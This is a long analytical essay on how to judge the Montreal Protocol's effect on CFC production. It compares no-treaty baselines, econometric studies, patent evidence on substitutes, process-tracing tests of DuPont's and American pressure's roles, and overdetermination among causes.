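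Even the fall in CFC production during the aerosol years probably overstates the effect of concern about ozone, because oil also became much more expensive then and CFCs are made from petroleum products. Auffhammer and colleagues estimate that American CFC production fell by about 2,400 tons for each dollar increase in the price of a barrel of oil, in 1995 dollars. They found that oil prices had no clear effect on production in other countries.

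The growth after 1982 suggests that national action eliminated the uses that were cheapest to eliminate and did not restrain the rest. If so, the baseline cannot assume that the cuts would have continued at the same annual rate. But the evidence against CFCs was much weaker in 1980 than in 1988, so governments acting alone might have gone much further after the Ozone Trends Panel's report than they had before.

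### Whether countries would have made the first cuts anyway

Economists have tried to answer the political question by looking for evidence of cooperation in what countries did. Murdoch and Sandler's *The voluntary provision of a pure public good* (1997) starts from a theory in which each country decides how much to cut for its own benefit, taking other countries' cuts as given. The result is a Nash equilibrium, in which no country could do better by changing its own decision alone. Under this theory, richer countries cut more because they can afford more protection and value it more. Murdoch and Sandler compared countries' cuts in CFC emissions in the late 1980s with their national incomes, allowing for differences in how much each country wanted to protect the ozone layer. Cuts rose almost in a straight line with income. They concluded that the cuts were consistent with countries acting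 alone, so the treaty may have recorded cuts that its members would have made anyway. Sandler and Murdoch's related working paper, *The Public Economics of the Montreal Protocol on the Ozone Layer*, attributes most of the variation in cuts to income and two measures of how much countries wanted to protect the ozone layer.

Larger cuts in richer countries are weak evidence about whether the treaty mattered, because the pattern is about as likely if it did as if it did not (a likelihood ratio close to 1). Rich countries used far more CFCs per person, so they would also have made larger cuts if the treaty had caused every country to halve its emissions. Countries also made these cuts before the treaty required them, but by then companies knew that limits were coming, so the early cuts may have been a response to the treaty.

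The data are also in dispute. Wagner (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good?*, points out that most of the emission figures were imputed, with compilers using a formula to fill in missing values. The figures overstate the cuts compared with what countries reported to UNEP, and Wagner argues that the formula itself created the link between income and cuts. Murdoch and Sandler (2009), in *The voluntary provision of a pure public good and the Montreal Protocol*, replied that the data, from the World Resources Institute, were the right ones to use because policymakers had them at the time and responded to them. That defence is fair for figures describing what governments believed about other countries, but weaker for the cuts themselves, which should reflect what each government actually did. If Wagner is right about the formula, the 1997 result provides little evidence about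 whether countries would have cut emissions without the treaty.

Swanson and Mason (2002), in *The Impact of International Environmental Agreements*, compared estimated paths of CFC emissions with and without cooperation and concluded that the treaty did have an effect. Their approach relies on the environmental Kuznets curve, the idea that pollution rises with income until a country is rich enough, then falls. It provides an explicit no-treaty baseline, which Murdoch and Sandler's test lacks. However, Auffhammer and colleagues note that in a 2001 version of the analysis, the turning point appears only in some versions of the equation, and that the analysis also relies on estimated data.

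Other work examines why countries joined the treaty or stayed out. Beron, Murdoch and Vijverberg (2003), in *Why cooperate?*, tested whether countries that did not ratify were free riding, that is, leaving the cuts to others while benefiting from the ozone those cuts protected. They rejected that explanation. Wagner (2016), in *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation*, uses ratification dates to estimate a model in which governments decide in each period whether to join, and membership becomes more attractive over time. Each new member can make joining more attractive to the others, for example because outsiders lose trading partners, or less attractive, because the new member's cuts protect everyone. If new members attract others, countries ratify sooner than they would if each government decided in isolation. Dugoua cites Wagner for the view that the trade measures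 encouraged nearly every country to join.

These estimates concern the third of the five outcomes, near-universal membership. They can help explain why a government joined in 1989 instead of 1995, but they do not show how much CFC it would have produced as a non-member. A country could stay outside the treaty and still stop using CFCs because its suppliers no longer made them.

### Production in anticipation of the treaty

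A treaty can also affect production before it exists. If companies expect that they will have to cut production by a percentage of an earlier year's output, they gain by producing more in that year. The Protocol measured its cuts against 1986 production, and Auffhammer and colleagues looked for signs that producers had raised their output in advance.

They had no figures for individual countries except the United States, so they treated the rest of the world, mostly the European Community and Japan, as a single player. Using annual data from 1958 to 1987, they estimated how much each side's production changed when the other side produced one more ton, allowing for oil prices and national income.

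| Period | Extra US production per extra ton elsewhere | Extra production elsewhere per extra US ton |
|---|---|---|
| 1958–1974, before the CFC hypothesis | 0.84 tons | 1.06 tons |
| 1975–1982, national bans but no treaty talks | 0.61 tons | 1.69 tons |
| 1983–1987, treaty talks | 0.58 tons | 1.78 tons |

Auffhammer and colleagues interpret the change as strategic. American companies limited production, possibly because they were ahead on substitutes, while European and Japanese companies increased it. They estimate that the net effect was about 200,000 extra tons in the four years before the treaty, or roughly 1% of all the CFCs ever made.

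The estimates are weaker evidence for anticipation than that summary suggests. Of the total rise of 0.72 tons in the right-hand column, 0.63 came in 1975–1982, when no treaty was being negotiated. Auffhammer and colleagues offer a simpler reason for the rise in that period, which is that foreign companies took over part of the market that American companies lost after the aerosol ban. The statistical tests compare each later period with the first, so they would detect a shift of this kind whether or not anyone expected a treaty. The model also has only 30 yearly observations.

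If the estimate is right, the extra 50,000 tons a year made up about 6% of production at the time. A baseline that extends the growth of 1983–1987 would then include some production that the treaty prompted, and so would exaggerate the treaty's effect. The correction is small compared with the difference between assuming growth and assuming no growth.

### Research on substitutes

In a 2025 study in the *Review of Economics and Statistics*, Dugoua examined whether the treaty led companies and scientists to work on replacements for CFCs. She listed 14 molecules that experts at the time considered the best candidates. Chemists had known of most of them for decades, but no one had worked out how to make them cheaply in bulk, whether they were toxic or how to adapt equipment to them. She searched scientific articles and American patents for every name of each molecule, and found 1,926 articles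 and 3,270 patents.

Both counts rose steeply after 1987, but patenting might have risen for other reasons, such as a good decade for the chemical industry. Dugoua therefore compared the substitutes with a control group of hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde. Industry uses these for similar purposes, but they have nothing to do with ozone. A general boom should have raised patents on both groups. This method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change for the control group from the change for the substitutes.

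For the control group, she chose the 28 pollutants whose counts had moved most closely in parallel with those of the substitutes before 1987. Compared with this group, each substitute gained about 21 extra patents a year from 1988 to 1992, an increase of nearly 400% over the earlier average of 5.4. Each also gained about 13 extra articles a year up to 1995, an increase of 576%. The effect on patents becomes statistically significant in 1989 and the effect on articles in 1990.

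These numbers count some documents repeatedly, since about 40% of the patents mention more than one substitute. Dugoua's second method, a synthetic control, treats all 14 molecules as one and compares them with a weighted mixture of pollutants that matched them up to 1985. It gives smaller but still large increases of 84 patents a year (about 135%) and 49 articles a year (about 177%), and these figures are safer to quote.

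Patents rose gradually over several years after the signing. Dugoua argues that this counts against sceptics' claim that companies already had substitutes and were waiting for a treaty before revealing them, because those companies would have rushed to protect what they had and patents would have jumped immediately. She also checked whether frightened consumers might have driven the research, and found a similar increase for molecules that do not appear in consumer appliances.

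Dugoua describes her baseline as a world with only limited national action, so her estimate of the treaty's effect includes the 1990 and 1992 amendments and the national laws that put the treaty into force. It also includes anything else that affected CFCs but not the other pollutants after 1987, such as the Ozone Trends Panel's report of March 1988. If that report would have led the United States to restrict CFCs at home even without the treaty, some of the extra patents would have appeared anyway. Comparing countries that ratified early with countries that ratified late might have separated the treaty's effect from the report's, but every high-income country ratified between April and December 1988.

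Even so, the result weakens the conclusion that economists drew from Murdoch and Sandler's work. In the standard theory, developed by the economist Scott Barrett, countries agree only on cuts that cost them little, so a treaty should not differ much from what they would do alone. Dugoua accepts that the 1987 cuts may have been modest in this sense. But she argues that they were binding, so companies had to find substitutes, and that this research made the next cuts cheaper. Governments could then agree in 1990 and 1992 to a full phase-out that had been out of reach in 1987. The treaty could therefore have had little direct effect on production in 1988 and a very large one by 1996. Her study measures patents, though, and does not estimate how much CFC production fell as a result.

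### One record, three baselines

A simple calculation shows how much the choice of baseline matters. It sets CFC production at 100 in 1987 and, because production fell by more than 80% within a decade, at 20 in 1997. For simplicity, it assumes a straight-line decline between those years. Three baselines then give three estimates of the treaty's effect.

| No-treaty baseline | Assumed change per year | Production in 1997 without the treaty | Treaty's effect in 1997 | Production avoided, 1988–1997 |
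|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continued growth | +3%, as in the world-avoided model | 134 | 114 | 6.2 times 1987 production |
| Flat production | 0% | 100 | 80 | 4.4 times |
| National action only | −3.5%, as in 1974–1982 | 70 | 50 | 2.6 times |

Actual production is the same in all three rows, but the estimated effect of the treaty is more than twice as large with the first baseline as with the third. Using the 1983–1987 growth rate would make the estimate larger still, with projected production of 182 in 1997 and a treaty effect of 162.

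The gap between the two assumptions widens over time. By 2065, the last year in the headline result of Newman and colleagues, growth of 3% a year would have multiplied 1987 production by ten, while a decline of 3.5% a year would have cut it to 6% of its 1987 level. Almost all the dramatic figures about the treaty come from assuming that 3% growth would have continued for most of a century.

The third row may be too optimistic, because the decline of 1974–1982 came mainly from replacing spray cans, and few cuts that cheap were left. It may also be too pessimistic, because governments in 1988 had much better evidence, and the United States, by its own estimates, stood to gain even if it cut CFCs alone. A more careful national-action baseline would treat each country separately. The United States and some European states might have phased out CFCs by themselves, while producers in countries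 that did nothing took over part of the market, as foreign companies seem to have done after the American aerosol ban. World production might then have fallen for a while and risen again.

### A score for effectiveness

Political scientists have tried to turn comparisons like these into a single number. Carsten Helm and Detlef Sprinz proposed the best-known version around 2000. It needs three quantities:

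effectiveness = (no-treaty level − actual level) / (no-treaty level − best level)

The no-treaty level is the pollution that would have occurred without an agreement. The best level is the one that would most benefit all the countries taken together, counting both the damage from pollution and the cost of avoiding it. A score of 0 means the treaty changed nothing, and 1 means it brought pollution to the best level. The score is useful because a treaty with a very ambitious text can still get 0, and a modest treaty on a hard problem can score high.

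In the example, suppose that the best level for 1997 was zero, although some uses, such as asthma inhalers, may have been worth keeping longer. The treaty then scores 0.85 with continued growth, 0.80 with flat production and 0.71 with national action only. The scores are close because actual production was already near the best level, so the numerator and denominator change by almost the same proportion. The score drops sharply only if countries would have made most of the cuts without a treaty. If production would have fallen to 30 without one, the treaty scores 0.33, and if it would have fallen to 20, the treaty scores 0. For ozone, the score therefore depends mainly on whether governments would have ended most CFC production alone. The choice between 3% growth and flat production hardly affects the score, although it greatly affects the estimated tons of production avoided.

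Helm and Sprinz applied the method to European agreements on sulphur and nitrogen oxides. They estimated the no-treaty level by asking experts on the countries concerned what would have happened, and found that the agreements had helped but had fallen well short of the best level. Critics, among them Oran Young, a political scientist who studies environmental treaties, object that giving the scores to decimal places makes a judgement look like a measurement. Two experts who disagree about what Britain would have done in 1990 will produce different scores from the same emissions data, and the formula provides no way to tell which expert is right.

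The objection is right, but it applies equally to people who never calculate a score. Anyone who says that the ozone treaty worked has a no-treaty level in mind, and using the formula at least requires them to write it down. The bigger risk with experts is hindsight. They already know that the substitutes worked and were affordable, so they may assume that companies would have found them without the Montreal Protocol. A score for the ozone treaty should therefore come with the range of the experts' answers and the reasoning behind the highest and the lowest.

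## Checking each factor against the order of events

Process tracing is a way to find out why governments signed the treaty, which even an exact estimate of its effects would not explain. A researcher works out what letters, memos and dates to expect if an explanation is true, then checks the detailed record of the case for them. The first outcome examined here is a narrow one, the September 1987 agreement to halve the main CFCs.

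### Hoop tests and smoking guns

The political scientist Stephen Van Evera sorted such checks into four kinds in 1997, and Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, reworked them into a framework many researchers now use. A true explanation must pass a hoop test. For example, a murder suspect must have been in town on the night of the murder to be guilty. Failing this test nearly rules the suspect out, but passing it proves little, because many innocent people were in town too. A smoking-gun test is like finding the suspect holding a recently fired gun. According to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, passing this kind of test strongly supports an explanation, while failing it weakens the explanation but does not eliminate it.

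The other two kinds are the straw-in-the-wind test, which gives weak evidence whether an explanation passes or fails it, and the doubly decisive test, which confirms one explanation and rules out the rest. Doubly decisive evidence is rare. Andrew Bennett notes in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) that the scheme draws informally on Bayesian logic, so a likelihood ratio can express the strength of each test.

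One claim is that the ozone hole led governments to sign. A hoop test is whether negotiators knew about the hole before the signing. A smoking gun would be a cabinet minute showing that ministers accepted controls because of the hole. Few ministers state their reasons that plainly, so such a minute would be hard to find even if the claim were true. The numbers below are invented, and the claim starts with a probability of 0.50.

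| Evidence | Chance of finding it if the claim is true | Chance if the claim is false | Probability if found | Probability if not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiators knew of the hole (hoop test) | 0.99 | 0.80 | 0.55 | 0.05 |
| A minute gives the hole as the reason (smoking gun) | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.45 |

The minute has a likelihood ratio of 0.20/0.01, or 20, so finding it turns even odds into odds of 20 to 1. Finding that negotiators knew of the hole has a ratio of only 1.24. Researchers often have to guess the probabilities behind these ratios. James Mahoney, who has written on the logic of the tests, warns that when those probabilities are very uncertain, hoop tests and smoking-gun tests become as weak as straw-in-the-wind tests.

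### The ozone hole

The ozone hole passes the hoop test, since *Nature* published the discovery 28 months before the signing. But the claim that the hole proved the danger in time for the treaty is true only if scientists had also traced the hole to CFCs by September 1987.

Benedick (2005), in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, told a Senate committee that during the talks most scientists considered the ozone hole an anomaly that might have had natural causes. An expedition was measuring the chemistry over Antarctica while the negotiators settled the last compromises, and it announced its first results about two weeks after the signing. The negotiators relied on models that could not reproduce the hole, so they cannot have calculated the halving as a remedy for Antarctica. Scientists later concluded that even holding chlorine at its existing level would have made the Antarctic loss permanent.

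People disagreed about this at the time. According to the Los Angeles Times' *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, most scientists already believed that CFCs caused the hole, and Rowland told the paper that the hole "changed everything" by convincing governments that there was a problem. Neither Rowland nor Benedick was neutral. Rowland had been defending the CFC hypothesis for thirteen years, and Benedick, who drew lessons from the treaty for climate policy, had reason to stress that governments acted before they had proof.

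A more modest claim is that the hole mattered politically. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, call it "a political trigger even if it was not a scientific one". In the spring of 1986 environmental groups demanded immediate cuts, and Lee Thomas, the head of the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), said that society could no longer risk experimenting with the atmosphere. A Dialogue Earth article on the treaty's twenty-fifth anniversary disputes even this claim, arguing that public opinion was not an important factor.

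The ozone hole cannot have started the process. A resolution adopted alongside the Vienna Convention in March 1985, before the hole was reported, had asked UNEP to call a conference on CFC controls, if possible in 1987. The lawsuit that forced the EPA to reconsider CFCs also came before that report. The hole may have made people accept stricter limits than they otherwise would have, but the evidence is mixed. A newsletter of the time, Montague's *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone*, reports that a company spokesman cited the 40% drop in ozone over the South Pole as one reason for DuPont's new policy. The company's full statement doesn't mention the hole and stresses that total global ozone had shown no persistent change in twenty years. DuPont sold CFCs and had an obvious motive for leaving the hole out, so the omission is only weak evidence that the hole didn't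 influence the company.

### Scientific agreement

Haas (1992), in *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, makes the strongest case for the scientists' influence. He draws on more than 35 interviews and on UNEP and State Department files to argue that an expert community first won over the United States and DuPont, and that other governments and companies then had to adapt to the changed situation.

Haas's community is broad, however. UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer*, a chart of its members, includes Rowland, Molina and Farman, but also Benedick and his superior at the State Department, John Negroponte. If Benedick, the chief negotiator, belongs to the community, the finding that it influenced American policy is partly true by definition. A fairer test is whether scientists persuaded people who had reasons to resist them. DuPont is one such case. In June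 1986 Joe Steed, its environmental manager for CFCs, and the atmospheric scientist Mack McFarland ran models like those in the latest international assessment. Growth in CFC production led to significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, senior managers accepted their advice to hold production at its existing level.

Litfin (1994) argues in *Ozone discourses* that this picture is incomplete because the knowledge itself was in dispute. She attributes much of the influence to "knowledge brokers", who interpret research for officials and choose which parts to stress. India Environment Portal's *Science backs the politically correct* summarises her argument as being that competition between bodies of knowledge was the critical factor in the negotiations.

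The projections were open to much dispute. Around 1980, the US National Academy of Sciences predicted an ozone loss of 16%, but its 1982 and 1983 reports suggested 2–4%. The results also depended heavily on assumptions about the market. In one set of scenarios that Haas cites, projected harm to public health was 90% greater if CFC emissions grew by 2.5% a year rather than 1.2%.

Haas and Litfin are easier to reconcile if we specify what the scientists agreed on. By 1986 all the models predicted serious depletion if emissions rose to three to five times their current level. DuPont accepted this in its statement but maintained that current emissions posed no immediate danger. This limited agreement was enough to justify a freeze but not a 50% cut. American negotiators, who had the same models, asked for a cut of 95%. Agreement among scientists may therefore have been necessary for any limit,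 but it can't explain why governments chose 50%. Litfin's point about interpretation applies to that choice.

The argument about ozone science may have continued because "consensus" can mean either agreement that a theory is correct or a shared body of evidence. Benedick calls the theory speculative and, in the same testimony, calls international scientific consensus essential. He means a common body of data and analysis, such as the assessment of nearly 1,100 pages that about 150 scientists began in 1984. Roger Pielke, in *More Problems With the FJC Science Manual for Federal Judges*, still disputes the claim that the science was settled before the policy was made.

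### DuPont and the substitutes

In many accounts, substitutes for CFCs came first. Legal Planet's *Climate Change, Ozone Depletion, and the New York Times* (2019) attributes the treaty's success partly to CFC manufacturers having replacements that were available or "in the pipeline". Those are two different claims, which can be checked separately against the dates.

| Date | DuPont's position | State of the substitutes |
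|---|---|---|
| 1979–1980 | Ends its research on alternatives | Possible in principle, at twice the cost of CFCs or more, after ten years of research |
| September 1986 | Supports a protocol to limit world emissions | About five years away, if the incentives exist |
| September 1987 | Sees no need for the treaty's cuts | Five to seven years away, at two to five times the cost |
| 4 March 1988 | Rejects deep cuts | Safety tests under way |
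| 24 March 1988 | Promises to end CFC production, without a date | At least five years away for refrigeration |

Some replacements were on sale in 1987. CFC-22, a less harmful compound related to the main CFCs, was already in large-scale production, but refrigerators that ran on CFC-12 could not use it without new equipment. HFC-134a, the compound DuPont was relying on, had not passed its safety tests when the company promised to stop making CFCs. That same week, Steed told the Los Angeles Times (*Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry*) that a promising replacement for a CFC solvent had turned out to be highly toxic to laboratory animals. As late as August 1988, users of CFCs knew of no alternative as efficient and durable, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Industry scrambles to find ozone-safe CFC substitutes*.

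Edward Parson, who wrote the history *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), concludes that the usual explanation reverses cause and effect. He set out the sequence in a reply printed in Grist's *No ozone regulations were not easy* (2011). Any competent chemist could list plausible alternatives soon after 1974, but companies had dropped their research by 1981 and resumed it only when the threat of regulation returned in 1986. The advances that showed substitutes could work came from early 1988 onwards, after governments had decided on the halving, and companies pursued them because of that decision.

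DuPont's own statement of September 1986 supports Parson's account and is better evidence than later recollections. The company wrote that neither the market nor regulatory policy had provided the incentives to commercialise substitutes. The statement fits less well with Parson's claim that in mid-1986 DuPont only repeated its 1979 message, and that people heard it more hopefully because environmental advocates and EPA officials presented it skilfully. DuPont's estimate of the time needed for substitutes had fallen from ten years to about five, so negotiators in 1987 had reason to expect some, although none were finished.

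The blog post *Lost in ozone again* (2011) challenges Parson by pointing out that DuPont patented a process for making HFC-134a in 1980, applied for more than twenty patents on alternatives around the time of the signing, and saw a large new market in them. All of this is compatible with Parson's sequence. A patent on a process does not show that the product is safe, affordable or suited to existing machines, and a company that saw limits coming would be expected to apply for patents just before the signing.

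A bolder version is that DuPont had a secret breakthrough and the American delegation pushed the treaty through to help the company against European rivals. Parson traces this story to a 1993 article based on interviews with executives at ICI, the British producer. The public statements in the table can't refute it, because a company with a secret would also have said that substitutes were years away. DuPont's later statements are better evidence against it. After promising to leave the CFC business, DuPont had good reason to reassure its customers, but it still told them to wait at least five years for substitutes. Dugoua's patent evidence also weighs against a secret breakthrough.

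Maxwell and Briscoe argue for a profit motive that doesn't depend on a secret. CFC-11 and CFC-12 had earned little since the late 1970s, and overcapacity kept American prices flat in real terms for more than a decade. Only a few large companies could make the substitutes, which they expected to sell for five to ten times as much, and customers would pay that only if governments limited CFCs. This explains well why DuPont could accept a treaty, but it doesn't explain the timing, because CFCs were already unprofitable when the company stopped its research. Something else must have changed by 1986. One possibility, which Maxwell and Briscoe describe, is that Steed and Kevin Fay, who ran the industry's lobby group, had come to believe that strict American regulation was inevitable unless industry acted first.

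The strongest evidence that science changed DuPont's position is the order of events in March 1988. Three senators had asked the company to honour an old pledge to stop making CFCs if they proved harmful. On 4 March its chairman, Richard Heckert, answered that the evidence did not call for dramatic reductions. The Ozone Trends Panel reported on 15 March. On 24 March Heckert wrote again to announce a complete phase-out, citing the report as "important new information", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killer*.

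If DuPont would have made the announcement anyway at a random date in the next two years, the chance of it falling within nine days of the report would be 9/730, or about 1.2%. If the report prompted the decision, the chance of a response that quick might be 50%. The likelihood ratio is about 40, which is strong evidence that the report determined the date. Maxwell and Briscoe may still be right that the company had in effect chosen its direction in 1986. Either way, the announcement came six months after the treaty was signed, so it cannot help explain the signing.

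### The lawsuit and the threat of American action

American pressure is the earliest documented factor. In October 1980 the EPA said that continued CFC emissions were a significant and growing threat to health. Section 157 of the Clean Air Act required the agency to regulate any substance it judged likely to damage the stratosphere in a way that could endanger the public. The Reagan administration took no further step. A lawyer at the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an environmental group, recalls in its *Clean Air Warrior* that the 1980 finding "was sitting on their desks". The NRDC sued on 27 November 1984.

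The two sides settled, and in May 1986 a federal judge ordered the EPA to propose a rule, or justify having none, within a year. The court later moved the deadlines to 1 December 1987 for a proposal and 1 August 1988 for a final decision. In June 1987, three months before the Montreal meeting, State Department lawyers Colson and Kennedy advised in *Evaluation of Litigation Risks in Relation to Government Decisions* that an EPA decision to take no action would not survive a challenge in court. In a 1986 memo, Kennedy had called the connection between the court case and the treaty talks "obvious".

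These memos are good evidence because their writers did not know the outcome and were not writing for the public. But they were writing for Negroponte, who could use their advice against opponents of the treaty inside the administration. The court had ordered the EPA only to decide by a certain date, and judges usually defer to an agency that gives reasons. A court might well have upheld a weak rule, though it would not have accepted the lack of any rule.

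The EPA kept to the court's timetable. It proposed its rule in December 1987, according to the Los Angeles Times' *EPA Seeks Curbs on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, and issued it the following August, with cuts that matched the treaty's. The United States would therefore probably have adopted some CFC rule in 1988 even if the Montreal talks had collapsed, so it is hard to defend a no-treaty baseline that assumes no new American controls. The prospect of limits at home also explains why American companies wanted a treaty, which would put their foreign competitors under limits too.

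It is harder to establish whether American pressure also moved other governments. The European Community was the main opponent of controls, and Benedick recalls that his team came across an official Community instruction drafted on the letterhead of Atochem, the French producer. In early 1987 American senators introduced bills that would have cut CFC use at home and restricted imports from countries that did not do the same. When Senator John Chafee asked at a hearing that May whether his bills were helping the talks, Benedick said yes. This is only straw-in-the-wind evidence, since a diplomat has reason to tell a senator that the senator's bills are useful. Smoking-gun evidence would be British or Japanese cabinet papers that recorded fear of the import restrictions.

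Events in Brussels provide another explanation. A committee of the past, present and future chairs of the environment ministers drafted the Community's positions. Haas notes that once Britain rotated out, the committee could support stricter controls, although Britain could still block them in the full council. Washington had nothing to do with the rotation. The two explanations are compatible, and the final text looks more like a bargain than a surrender, since the Americans had asked for a 95% cut and settled for 50%.

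### The tightening of 1990

By the time of the 1990 London decision to end CFC production completely, the science was no longer in doubt. Aircraft had detected chlorine monoxide, a product of the reactions that destroy ozone, inside the Antarctic hole, and the Ozone Trends Panel had found losses of 1.7 to 3% over the Northern Hemisphere. People cited these findings when they changed their minds. *The Nation* (1988), in the Los Angeles Times, reports that Thomas used the panel's report when he called for a complete ban in September 1988. Proof of damage therefore passes tests for the 1990 decision that it fails for the 1987 treaty.

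Substitutes also become a possible cause. Electronics companies were learning to clean circuit boards with water-based solutions, or to make boards that needed no cleaning, instead of waiting for DuPont to invent a new solvent. If Parson is right, the 1987 treaty had produced much of this progress, so substitutes were an effect of the first agreement and a cause of the second. Robert Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, accepts that regulation pushed companies to develop new technology, but he thinks such accounts underrate the companies' power over which technologies came next. DuPont's campaign to keep HCFCs legal as a transitional product is an example.

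The evidence that payments mattered is also stronger for 1990 than for 1987, when the fund did not exist. In March 1989 the United States and the European countries agreed to faster cuts, and developing countries opposed the new timetable because of the cost, according to NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest*. Fifteen months later the industrial countries agreed to pay, and the developing countries accepted the phase-out. Because the payments addressed a specific objection, this sequence is much stronger evidence than the existence of a fund alone. The developing countries had also asked for guaranteed access to the new technology. Industrial countries promised to help but rejected compulsory licensing, which would have forced companies to share it. The agreement went through anyway, so compulsory licensing was not necessary.

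### What one case can settle

The order of events rules out three explanations for the 1987 treaty, at least in their strong form. When governments signed, scientists had not yet shown that CFCs caused the hole or agreed that current emissions were already harmful, and finished substitutes for the main uses were not yet on sale. Of the remaining explanations, American legal pressure has the best support. It began before the hole was discovered and before DuPont changed its position, it appears in documents from the time, and it helps explain why DuPont moved in 1986 and not earlier. The political effect of the hole has weaker support because the evidence is mostly statements by people with a stake in the matter. This ranking could change if European archives showed that governments there paid little attention to Washington.

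Ranking explanations of one event does not show that the top-ranked factor would matter elsewhere. As Mahoney describes it on BetterEvaluation, process tracing combines existing generalisations with observations from a single case to reach conclusions about that case. For instance, the judgement that DuPont was unlikely to reverse itself by chance within nine days relies on general knowledge of how large companies make decisions. The conclusion concerns DuPont in 1988 and does not estimate how often a scientific report would change a dominant producer's position in another industry.

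Defenders of process tracing have a good answer to the complaint that one case cannot decide between several causes. They judge evidence by how well it discriminates between explanations, and a single memo can do that better than a dozen loosely similar treaties. Doctors diagnose individual patients in this way. Their best reply to the question of how one case can inform others is that process tracing uncovers the steps between a cause and its effect, and anyone can look for the same steps elsewhere. In the ozone case, a statute obliged a regulator to act, a court set a date, and the largest producer came to prefer one world rule to a strict national one. Someone planning a treaty on another industry can check whether such a statute exists and whether the main producer fears it. If neither is true, this route is closed, though another may be open. Even if both are true, only other cases can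 show how often the route leads to a treaty.

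## When several causes were present and fewer would have been enough

American legal pressure is the best-supported explanation for the 1987 treaty, but governments might have signed without it. By then the ozone hole had alarmed the public, scientists had produced a common assessment, and DuPont had publicly supported limits on world emissions. The usual test for a cause is to ask whether the outcome would have happened without it. That test can fail to identify a cause if some of these factors would have been enough without the rest.

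### Two fires and a ban that came second

In 1927 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin held a railway liable for destroying a man's timber in a forest fire. The railway's engine had started one fire, which merged with another of unknown origin, and either fire alone would have destroyed the timber. The railway could truthfully say that the timber would have burned anyway, but the same defense would have worked for whoever lit the other fire, and then neither fire would have caused the loss. Philosophers call this overdetermination, when more causes are present than the outcome needs, so removing any one of them would change nothing.

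Pre-emption is a related problem, in which one cause produces the effect before a back-up cause can. In 1975 Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced that it would stop using CFCs as propellants. Other consumer companies followed, according to Maxwell and Briscoe, and the federal ban came three years later. Without the announcement, the ban would probably have taken the CFCs out of the company's spray cans anyway. By the usual test, therefore, the announcement did not cause the change, although it plainly did.

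Dates can settle a case of pre-emption by showing that the back-up cause came too late to have an effect. They help much less when two causes were both active. The sociologist Grundmann (2002), in *Transnational Policy Networks and the Role of Advocacy Scientists*, quotes Winfried Lang, the Austrian diplomat who chaired the ozone talks, on why the European Community gave way. American delegates had courted the media to raise public expectations, and Lang left it to later researchers to say whether this or the Europeans' own rethinking had changed their position. If either alone would have been enough, researchers could find good evidence for both and still have no way to choose between them.

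### Five factors and 7,581 rules

A toy model shows how little we can learn from one success. Suppose five factors decide whether governments sign a treaty on a chemical: few producers, a powerful government that wants limits, visible damage, a shared scientific assessment, and support for a limit from the largest producer. In September 1987 all five were present, and governments signed.

Each factor is either present or absent, so there are 32 possible combinations. A rule specifies which of them lead to a treaty.

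| Rule | Combinations that lead to a treaty | Treaty with all five factors? | Treaty with one factor missing? | Factors that must be missing to prevent a treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one suffices | 31 | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Any three suffice | 16 | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Any four suffice | 6 | Yes | Yes | 2 |
| All five are required | 1 | Yes | No | 1 |

If any three of the five factors were enough, governments would still have signed without DuPont's support, because four factors would remain. The same is true of each of the others, so none of the five counts as necessary under the usual test. Because that test removes only one factor at a time, it doesn't show that removing all five would have prevented the treaty. If all five factors were required, each was necessary. The signing is consistent with both rules because all five were present.

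Other rules treat the factors unequally, such as "few producers, plus either visible damage or a shared assessment". If adding a factor can never turn a success into a failure, five factors allow 7,581 (a Dedekind number) possible rules. A single success with all five factors present excludes only the rule under which treaties never succeed, leaving 7,580.

For any one factor, say DuPont's support, the remaining rules divide as follows:

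- In 167 rules it is necessary. There are 168 rules for the other four factors, and each of them except "never" can be combined with the requirement that DuPont agree.
- In another 167 it makes no difference, because the outcome depends only on the other four.
- In the remaining 7,246 it belongs to some successful combinations but not to all of them.

No factor is necessary in 6,894 of the 7,580 rules, or 91%, so anyone who calls a factor necessary based on this one success is relying almost entirely on other information. The 91% is not the probability that the ozone treaty could have succeeded with any one of its causes missing, since nobody has reason to think all the rules are equally likely.

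### Why Grundmann rejects single explanations

Scholars have often explained the ozone treaty by a single kind of cause. Grundmann (1998), in *The strange success of the Montreal Protocol*, describes two conventional explanations. The economic explanation is that a chemical company wanted the high profits available in a market with few sellers. The other is that a community of experts agreed and governments followed. Grundmann finds both inadequate. He argues that two policy networks, one for controls and one against, competed for years, and that the network for controls won by recruiting its opponents' allies until the other network collapsed. Grundmann (1996), in *Mending the Ozone Layer*, had already presented this account as a way to combine interests, knowledge and power in one explanation.

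Grundmann's later work describes six reports on the state of ozone science in the early 1980s, commissioned by bodies such as NASA, the European Community and the British government. Robert Watson, who led the effort to replace them with one international assessment, told Grundmann that industry looked for the differences between them. The single report appeared in 1986, twelve years after Molina and Rowland's paper. Grundmann accepts that governments used such reports to justify controls, but doubts that the reports drove the decision. He gives more credit to scientists who campaigned in public, Rowland above all, and to American environmental groups working abroad. Those groups were so effective in Britain that in April 1987 the British government asked the State Department to restrain them.

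Grundmann (2018), in *Ozone and climate governance*, points out that the American spray-can ban had changed what companies wanted. American producers complained that the ban gave European rivals an unfair advantage, which may explain why they began to reconsider international controls in 1986. If so, the profit motive came partly from earlier regulation, which scientists such as Rowland had campaigned for.

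Grundmann argues convincingly that neither explanation is adequate alone. CFCs had stopped earning much years before DuPont supported a treaty, so the profit motive was not sufficient. But both factors may still have been necessary. Moreover, his objection applies to a cruder version of the profit explanation than the one Maxwell and Briscoe defend, since they also credit the ozone hole and the threat of American regulation.

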